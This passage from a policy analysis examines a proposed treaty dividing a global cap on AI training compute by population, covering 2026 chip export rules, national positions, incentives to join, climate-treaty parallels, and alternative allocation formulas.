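A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of compute. That is only about 760 H100s, which could do roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a year. Data centres that link up to share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's compute among them. Data centres already serving Chinese customers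 above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

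The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Straits Times expects it to hurt Chinese companies that train in Malaysia and Thailand (*US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, 2026). Singapore responded cautiously. Its government is discussing the details with Washington and doesn't condone companies that use their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

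Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. They were friendly in public, but Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

Indonesia and Brazil would both gain under a population treaty, and together they would have 6.1 percent of the world's training rights, more than the United States. But if these curbs stayed in place, American companies would find it easier than local ones to use Indonesia's training rights, because an Indonesian company would need an American licence for its chips and an American company building in Indonesia wouldn't.

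Chinese companies would have less to lose. If the treaty counted training by location, the small entitlements of Malaysia and Singapore would soon limit how much they could train there anyway, and they would have good reason to train in China, which has a much larger entitlement.

### India, Europe and the Gulf

India could determine whether the United States and its partners hold more training rights than China. The United States, the European Union and Japan would together have 11 percent of the world's training rights, compared with China's 17 percent. With India they would have 29 percent. India would also have about a quarter of the permits that American companies would want to buy, so it could ask for money, chips and access to models in return.

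India would be able to choose between selling its permits to the United States and building its own industry. The Compute Coalition study by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy ranks India fifth among countries for data centre profitability, and finds that it would rise to second if it could finish projects a year sooner. Until it can build that quickly, India's influence would come mainly from the permits it could sell or withhold, and withholding them would cost it several billion dollars a year at the prices considered earlier.

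The European Union would gain standing without gaining much compute. Its share of training rights would be close to its present share of chips, but it would be allowed to do nearly 30 percent more training than the United States, which now has far more compute. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Europe might still struggle to benefit, because Germany, its largest country, has the slowest construction of any country in their comparison.

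The Gulf states would lose one of their main ways of gaining influence over AI. The United Arab Emirates ranks alongside the United States at the top of the same comparison because it builds so quickly. Under the population rule, it could use that speed only to add inference capacity, unless it bought permits. It could afford some, since permits for 100,000 H100-equivalents training all year would cost about $880 million at $1 an hour each. But the government would be paying for a right it now has for free, and it would depend on sellers such as India and Nigeria.

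Singapore has less room to adjust. It would lose nearly all its training rights, and it already needs American approval for new chips. It could still earn money by financing data centres in neighbouring countries or by running a market for permits.

### Countries that control the supply

Taiwan and the Netherlands together have about 0.5 percent of the world's people, so the rule would give them very little training compute. They would keep their influence because other countries depend on Taiwan's chip factories and the Netherlands' chipmaking machines.

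Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. According to Epoch AI, its leading process fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as that of SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Export controls keep those machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own before 2030. South Korea has similar influence through memory. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

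A tight cap would give chip suppliers less control over training. Using the full cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 800,000 H100s worldwide, and manufacturers shipped more than five times that many H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, the United States and China could still use their full entitlements for years with the chips they already have. Countries with few chips, such as Nigeria, could not, and India might fall short too. Suppliers would have much more control over training if the cap were loose or growing, and over inference under any cap.

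Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US economy, based on a model that includes a crisis over Taiwan. The population formula would also raise the question of who may use Taiwan's share. Although that share is only about 0.3 percent of the world total, Beijing would probably claim it as part of China's, and neither side could easily give way.

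Countries that make chips would also have most of the power to enforce a treaty, because they could refuse to supply a government that cheated. The United States would be both the biggest loser from the rule and one of its main enforcers. Cutting off chip supplies would have less effect on China as its own chip production grew.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is trying to lead an international group on AI that includes many of the countries that would gain from the rule. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes WAICO's aims as promoting international cooperation on AI and making the technology "beneficial, safe and fair".

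China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. Xinhua also names China and Laos. These ten of the 29 founders have about 31 percent of the world's population, so under the population rule they would have more training rights than the United States, the European Union, Japan and India combined.

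WAICO's members would not necessarily act as a bloc. The organization's reported aims include no plan to pool or divide compute, and members such as Brazil and Indonesia have their own reasons to deal with American companies. If the population rule came into force, China could still use WAICO to encourage members to coordinate permit sales or set a minimum price.

China would need something to offer in return. According to China Economic Review, Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Data centres would be more valuable to them, but Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. The United States could offer members chips and immediate buyers for their permits, so it might win over many of them even if China had better relations with their governments.

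### Whether spreading training rights would make AI safer

Dividing training compute by population would make it much harder for one state to dominate AI development. A common measure of concentration is one divided by the sum of countries' squared shares, which gives the number of countries with equal shares that would be just as concentrated. That number is less than two for present chip holdings and about fourteen for population.

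The case for spreading the rights is that AI could give enormous military and economic power to whoever leads in AI development. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, argued at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". If several countries could build advanced models, none could easily use AI to coerce the others or make a careless decision on everyone's behalf.

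Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy care more about which countries lead. They argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so an AI race led by them would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. By that reasoning, giving China four times the American entitlement would be dangerous. But the rule would also give six democracies (India, the European Union, the United States, Indonesia, Brazil and Japan) a combined 35 percent, twice China's share, though most of them would take years to use their shares themselves.

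A more general objection is that each additional country training frontier models adds a place where an accident, theft or deliberate misuse could happen. BIS gave a similar reason for the Diffusion Rule, warning of "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models". More developers could also make it harder to agree on safety standards, because each would worry about falling behind the others.

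The size of the cap determines how serious these risks are. The table compares two caps, showing the rights each would create and what a government could gain from a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder below roughly that size.

| | Cap of 10²⁸ FLOP | Cap equal to the present total |
|---|---|---|
| Countries entitled to at least one run of 10²⁶ FLOP a year | 19 | more than 100 |
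| Extra training from the hidden site, United States | 30% | 1% |
| Extra training from the hidden site, China | 7% | 0.3% |
| Extra training from the hidden site, United Arab Emirates | 900% | 36% |

Under the loose cap, the most important effect would be the larger number of possible developers. Over a hundred countries could legally train a frontier model, and a shortage of chips would be the main obstacle. Governments would gain so little from a hidden site that few would build one. If permits were tradable, most training would stay in the United States, so the rule would create fewer new developers but do little to reduce American dominance. Supporters of the loose cap would need a separate limit on single training runs to address the danger from very capable models.

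Cheating would be the bigger problem under the tight cap. Few countries could train a frontier model on their own entitlement, but a hidden site of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months. The countries with the most chips would find it easiest to cheat. If the United States and China each secretly used 1 percent of their chips for training, the United States would add 144,000 H100-equivalents and China 20,000. American training would then exceed China's, even though China's legal entitlement would be four times as large. Other countries would have far fewer chips to hide, so a poorly enforced tight cap could leave the same two states dominant and make their work harder to see.

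With reliable inspections, a tight cap would do the most to limit both domination and the number of dangerous projects, though it would become less restrictive as methods improved. If the cap were 1 percent of the present total, only three countries could each do one 10²⁶ FLOP run a year. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, nineteen countries could build an equally capable model after about fifteen months, and more than a hundred could after a little over four years.

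## Testing whether governments would accept the division

Most of the world's people live in countries that would gain from the population rule, but a treaty binds only the governments that join it. No cap would work without the United States, which would have to give up most of its training or buy permits from other countries. In September 2026, President Trump rejected any slowdown in American AI development. A gradual transition or a guaranteed minimum share would make the rule cheaper for the United States, but countries with permits to sell would earn less.

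### When a country would join

A government that weighed only its national interest would join if:

**value of its entitlement + payments received + added safety > value of staying out**

Payments are negative for a country that buys permits. Added safety is the benefit a country gets when other countries limit their training. A country outside the treaty could train without limit, but members might punish it, for example by refusing to sell it chips.

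The table applies this test to five cases. As in the earlier payment example, the cap equals current training compute and permits cost $1 per chip-hour.

| | Yearly payment | Main reason to join | Main reason to stay out | Could it block the treaty alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pays about $36 billion | Limits on rivals' training | Unlimited training at no extra cost | Yes |
| China | Receives about $3.7 billion | Four times the American entitlement | Foreign inspections, and a limit on later growth | Yes, in practice |
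| India | Receives $8.6–9.2 billion | Income and bargaining power | A limit on models it may want to build later | Not yet |
| European Union | Between paying $0.3 billion and receiving $1.3 billion | Safety | It may need to buy permits later | No |
| Nigeria | Receives about $1.5 billion | Income | Little, unless inspections are costly | No |

The American payment is small relative to the country's yearly output, at about 0.1 percent of roughly $32 trillion. Assuming an AI catastrophe would cost the United States one year's output, the payment would be worth making if the cap lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points.

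But that safety comes from the cap, whatever formula divides it. If the treaty divided the same cap by present use, the United States would be just as safe and pay nothing. So even an American government very worried about AI would push for a different formula.

China could block the treaty by staying out, because Washington would be unlikely to limit American companies while Chinese ones trained freely. India has too little compute for its absence to matter much today, though foreign companies might move there to escape the cap. India and Nigeria would have little reason to join without the United States, which would buy most of the permits.

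A smaller treaty would not require persuading the whole world, but a population formula would then favour China even more. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO sign first and press other states to follow. If those countries divided a compute cap among themselves by population, China would get about 59 percent and the United States about 15 percent. In a treaty between these two countries alone, China would get 80 percent.

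The two countries would also have to trust each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause between a leader and a follower. The pause can hold if each country's gain from it at least covers the cost of the inspections that discourage cheating. In the paper's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months. Cooperation stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the period to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

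Gan presents these numbers as illustrations. In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The treaty would therefore need more monitoring if China bought more chips to use its large entitlement under the population rule. Racing also remains a stable outcome, because each country does best to race if it expects the other to.

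### What governments said in 2026

President Trump opposes the cap itself, so a better formula for dividing compute would not win his support. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC13 Houston, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details. Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he said he would rather not cooperate with China on AI, arguing that a leader doesn't open its technology to a rival (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

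Congress was more divided. ABC13 Houston reports that the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted some guardrails without losing the American edge over China, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for action to slow development. Neither offered a concrete plan. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that even Amodei has conceded that the United States and China may be unable to agree on a verifiable limit.

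China has offered developing countries AI technology and training courses, but not a share of a limited total of compute. Xi spoke on 13 September at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. He promised an open-source AI community, help with developing language models, and seminars and training courses, according to Xinhua's *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026). He also called for global AI rules based on consensus, but didn't propose limiting or dividing compute. The summit's joint declaration described AI as an immense opportunity for growth and development, according to Zhang's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026).

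India wants freedom to build its own AI. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that "we believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", according to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) describes India's approach as a path between Washington and Beijing. A cap would restrict that freedom in principle. But if the global cap equalled the amount of training the world does now, India could do at least twelve times as much training as it does today before it needed to buy a permit.

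India may care less about slowing the most advanced models than about using AI. In November, its IT minister repeated the aim of making India the world's capital of AI applications (Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw*, 2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said wider adoption was a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown. The Indian government might therefore welcome income from permits without caring much about training.

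The European Union is more open to a slowdown. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions* that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and planned to bring the leading American developers together to discuss risks. She also said Europe could get the most value from AI without developing the most advanced models itself. A government with that view would lose little by accepting a limit.

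Other countries objected at the UN to the concentration of AI in a few hands. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that Malaysia's foreign minister said the Global South couldn't simply host data centres while others made the decisions. Cameroon wanted technology to benefit all humanity and linked access to reform of international finance. Germany called for common safety requirements for the most capable models. None of these governments asked for equal shares per person. The population rule would address some of their complaints, although Malaysia would probably lose training rights under it.

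### Equal shares in climate negotiations

Climate negotiators have discussed equal emissions shares per person for more than thirty years without adopting them. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi criticised an American research institute for ranking India and China among the five countries most responsible for global warming. They argued that everyone has an equal claim to the capacity of oceans and forests to absorb emissions, so each country should get a share in proportion to its population. Countries that emitted less than their share could sell the rest.

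Aubrey Meyer, co-founder of the Global Commons Institute, proposed a gradual way to divide greenhouse gas emissions by population, called contraction and convergence. Governments would first agree on a shrinking limit for world emissions. National shares would start near present emissions and become equal per person by a set date, such as 2045. African governments supported the idea at the Kyoto negotiations in 1997, and a British royal commission endorsed it in 2000.

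In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against signing any climate treaty that set new limits for rich countries without setting them for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The population rule might meet the first condition, since every country would have a limit, although India's would not restrict it at first. It would probably fail the condition on economic harm. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 could block it.

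The Kyoto Protocol set targets relative to past emissions, so countries that had emitted a lot per person could continue to do so. The European Union agreed to cut emissions by 8 percent, the United States by 7 percent and Japan by 6 percent, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8 percent. President Clinton's administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target. Nearly every country joined, but the pledges don't have to add up to any global limit. Even though it could choose its own target, the United States has left twice under President Trump. If governments chose their AI limits the same way, the United States could pledge to stay below a level it never expected to reach.

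The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which successfully phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, included a per-person threshold. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to comply, and a later fund helped pay their costs. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. But it used population to decide which countries could wait, and industrial countries' limits were still based on their past use. Companies were also developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, while AI developers have no comparable substitute for training compute.

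India might still support the principle if someone proposed it for AI. In 2007, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised that India's emissions per person would never exceed the average of developed countries. He was defending India's freedom to grow, much as Jaishankar now defends its freedom to build AI models.

### Public support for equal shares

People seem more willing than their governments to share globally. In *How to win public support for a global carbon tax* (2019), Stefano Carattini, Steffen Kallbekken and Anton Orlov surveyed about 5,000 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They tested several versions of the tax, including one that would divide the revenue equally among everyone in the world. Support was above 80 percent in India and between half and two-thirds in Australia, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In the United States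 it ranged from just over 40 to just under 60 percent, depending on the version.

*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch, 2025) found similar support in a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries and further surveys of 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. The further surveys described a worldwide cap on carbon emissions, with permit revenue paying every adult about $30 a month. Americans were told that a typical person in their country would lose $85 a month, and 54 percent of them still supported the plan. Among Europeans, 76 percent supported it. A method that hides each person's answer found no sign that people were exaggerating their support.

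The American permit bill for AI would be much smaller, at $36 billion a year, or about $9 a month per American, and companies would pay it first. But someone who supports payments to poor people may not want China to have four times the American training entitlement. No known survey includes a question about dividing compute by population. Finke finds evidence of public support for limiting AI in the United States and the United Kingdom, but little data from most other countries.

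### Moral objections and replies

Investors built data centres under rules that let them train as much as they liked, and they can reasonably object if governments change those rules suddenly. However, regulation often reduces the value of a business, and few people think a company has a permanent right to the laws in force when it invested. Most AI chips also wear out or become outdated within about five years. These investors therefore have a good claim to advance notice or temporary compensation, but a much weaker claim to a permanent share of the world's training.

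A related argument is that those who built the industry earned a larger share of it. The philosopher Luc Bovens made a similar case for carbon in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011), drawing on John Locke's idea that people can acquire a claim to common land by working on it. American companies took large risks to develop AI, and American taxpayers funded much of the early research. But Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory were also necessary, and people all over the world wrote the text that developers used to train their models. The suppliers were paid for their work, but most of the writers were not. A division by contribution would probably still favour the United States, but nobody has shown that it would give the country 72 percent.

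Agarwal and Narain could say that nobody made the atmosphere, but people designed, manufactured and paid for compute. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that things people make belong to someone from the start, so nobody may divide them as if they had appeared from nowhere.

A supporter could reply that the rule leaves every chip with its owner and divides only the permission to train. That permission becomes scarce because governments agree to a cap. If they adopt the cap because advanced AI could endanger everyone, each person has an equal interest in how much of that risk others are allowed to create.

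This reply works best for a cap with a real safety purpose, and it doesn't fully establish equal shares. People who face the same risk may deserve an equal say in whether to allow it, but that is different from a right to sell a share of it. This weakens the comparison with the atmosphere, though the comparison still gives present holders no automatic right to most of the permits.

Critics could also object that governments would receive the shares meant for individuals. A dictator would receive the full share of people who have no say in how he uses it, and officials might steal the proceeds from selling permits, as prosecutors and auditors alleged after some sales of Kyoto permits. Any treaty that allocates rights to states has this problem, including one based on present use, but it damages a population formula more because the case for that formula rests entirely on the claims of individuals.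 Auctioning the permits and paying people directly would better respect those claims, but a payment of about $6 a year would be expensive to deliver.

Finally, equal shares ignore need. In *Just Emissions* (2012), the philosopher Simon Caney argues that people care about what energy lets them do, such as heating a home or cooking, and not about emissions themselves. A fair share therefore depends on what else people have, and equal shares can be unfair to someone with fewer alternatives. The argument applies even more strongly to training compute, because most people need a good doctor or a reliable power supply far more than the right to train a model.

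Tradable permits partly address Caney's objection, since a government can sell them and spend the money on clinics. The $6 would be close to 1 percent of the yearly income of someone living on $2 a day, but almost nothing to the average American. A formula based on need would give Nigeria more and China less, but governments would have to agree on how to measure need, which is harder than counting people.

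### Other ways to divide the cap

Other formulas would bring the United States closer to its present share. The table divides the cap in proportion to economic output at market exchange rates, using approximate International Monetary Fund figures for 2025. The last column shows what the United States would pay for permits each year in the same payment example.

| Rule | United States | China | India | Sub-Saharan Africa | American permit bill |
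|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 72% | 10% | 0.3–1.5% | under 0.3% | none |
| Share of world output | 26% | 17% | 3.5% | about 2% | $24 billion |
| Population | 4.2% | 17% | 17.8% | 15.7% | $36 billion |
| Half grandfathering, half population | 38% | 13.5% | 9–10% | about 8% | $18 billion |

China would receive about 17 percent under either output or population, so it has no strong reason to insist on equal shares per person. If governments adjusted output for differences in the cost of living, China would get 19 or 20 percent and the United States about 15 percent. China's share of world population is also falling. India and sub-Saharan Africa would lose more than 80 percent of their permit income if the treaty divided compute by output at market exchange rates instead of by population.

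The even mix halves every country's gain or loss. Without trade, the United States would still have to cut its training by nearly half. Negotiators could also choose a different weight, *w*, for present holdings:

**share = w × share of present compute + (1 − w) × share of population**

To keep half of the world's training rights, the United States would need a weight of about two-thirds. India would then receive about 6 percent, still at least four times its present share of compute. The Indian government could accept that as better than no treaty, or reject it because the United States would get eight times as much with less than a quarter of the people.

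### Phase-in, compensation and a minimum share

Negotiators could keep equal shares as the goal but make them easier for the United States to accept. The next table adds up permit payments over ten years, assuming the cap, the permit price and each country's amount of training stay the same. Under the phase-in, shares start at present levels and move a tenth of the way to population shares each year. The minimum share guarantees every country half of its present training and divides what remains by population among the others. The minimum-share calculation leaves out small holders such as Singapore, whose guarantees would take a few more points from everyone else.

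| Rule | United States pays | India receives | Sub-Saharan Africa receives | China receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population from the start | $356 billion | $86–92 billion | $81–83 billion | $37 billion |
| Ten-year phase-in | $160 billion | $39–41 billion | $36–37 billion | $17 billion |
| Permanent even mix | $178 billion | $43–46 billion | $40–41 billion | $18 billion |
| Minimum of half of present training | $189 billion | $55–61 billion | $54–55 billion | $7 billion |

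A phase-in would cost the winners 55 percent of their income in the first decade, but they would receive the full amount after that. The even mix would permanently cost them half of their income.

The United States would pay similar amounts under the minimum share and the even mix, but the winners' gains would differ. India would receive about 12 percent of the world's training rights under the minimum share, compared with 9 or 10 percent under the mix, because the mix also gives China and other present holders rights for the compute they have. China would get only about 11 percent, close to its present share. If China actually has 15 percent of the world's compute, it would have to buy permits. India and China might therefore support different compromises, which American negotiators could exploit.

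Compensation could produce the same payments as the even mix if sellers returned half of their permit income to the United States. Sellers would still hold the permits, however, and could choose their buyers. Compensation could also end after a few years. If India returned half of its income for five years, it would give up $21 billion to $23 billion and then keep all of its later income. If the treaty banned trade in permits, sellers would have no income from which to compensate American chip owners.

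*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes how leading states could offer compute, access to models or part of the profits to countries that follow safety rules. Under the population rule, unlike in most proposals to share the benefits of AI, the leading state would itself need an incentive to join. Dennis and colleagues also warn that leaders may refuse to share for strategic reasons, or may use what they share to pressure weaker countries. A government that resists giving away some of its compute is unlikely to accept a rule that gives away most of its right to train.

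A phase-in also gives sellers little protection if the United States leaves early. India would receive only about $9 billion over the first five years, as much as it would in one year under the full rule. Finke recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, partly because governments hesitate to join treaties they can't leave. With such a clause, an American government could stay while payments were low and withdraw as they grew. India and African governments could demand a deposit that the United States would lose by leaving, or prefer a minimum share that pays them from the first year.
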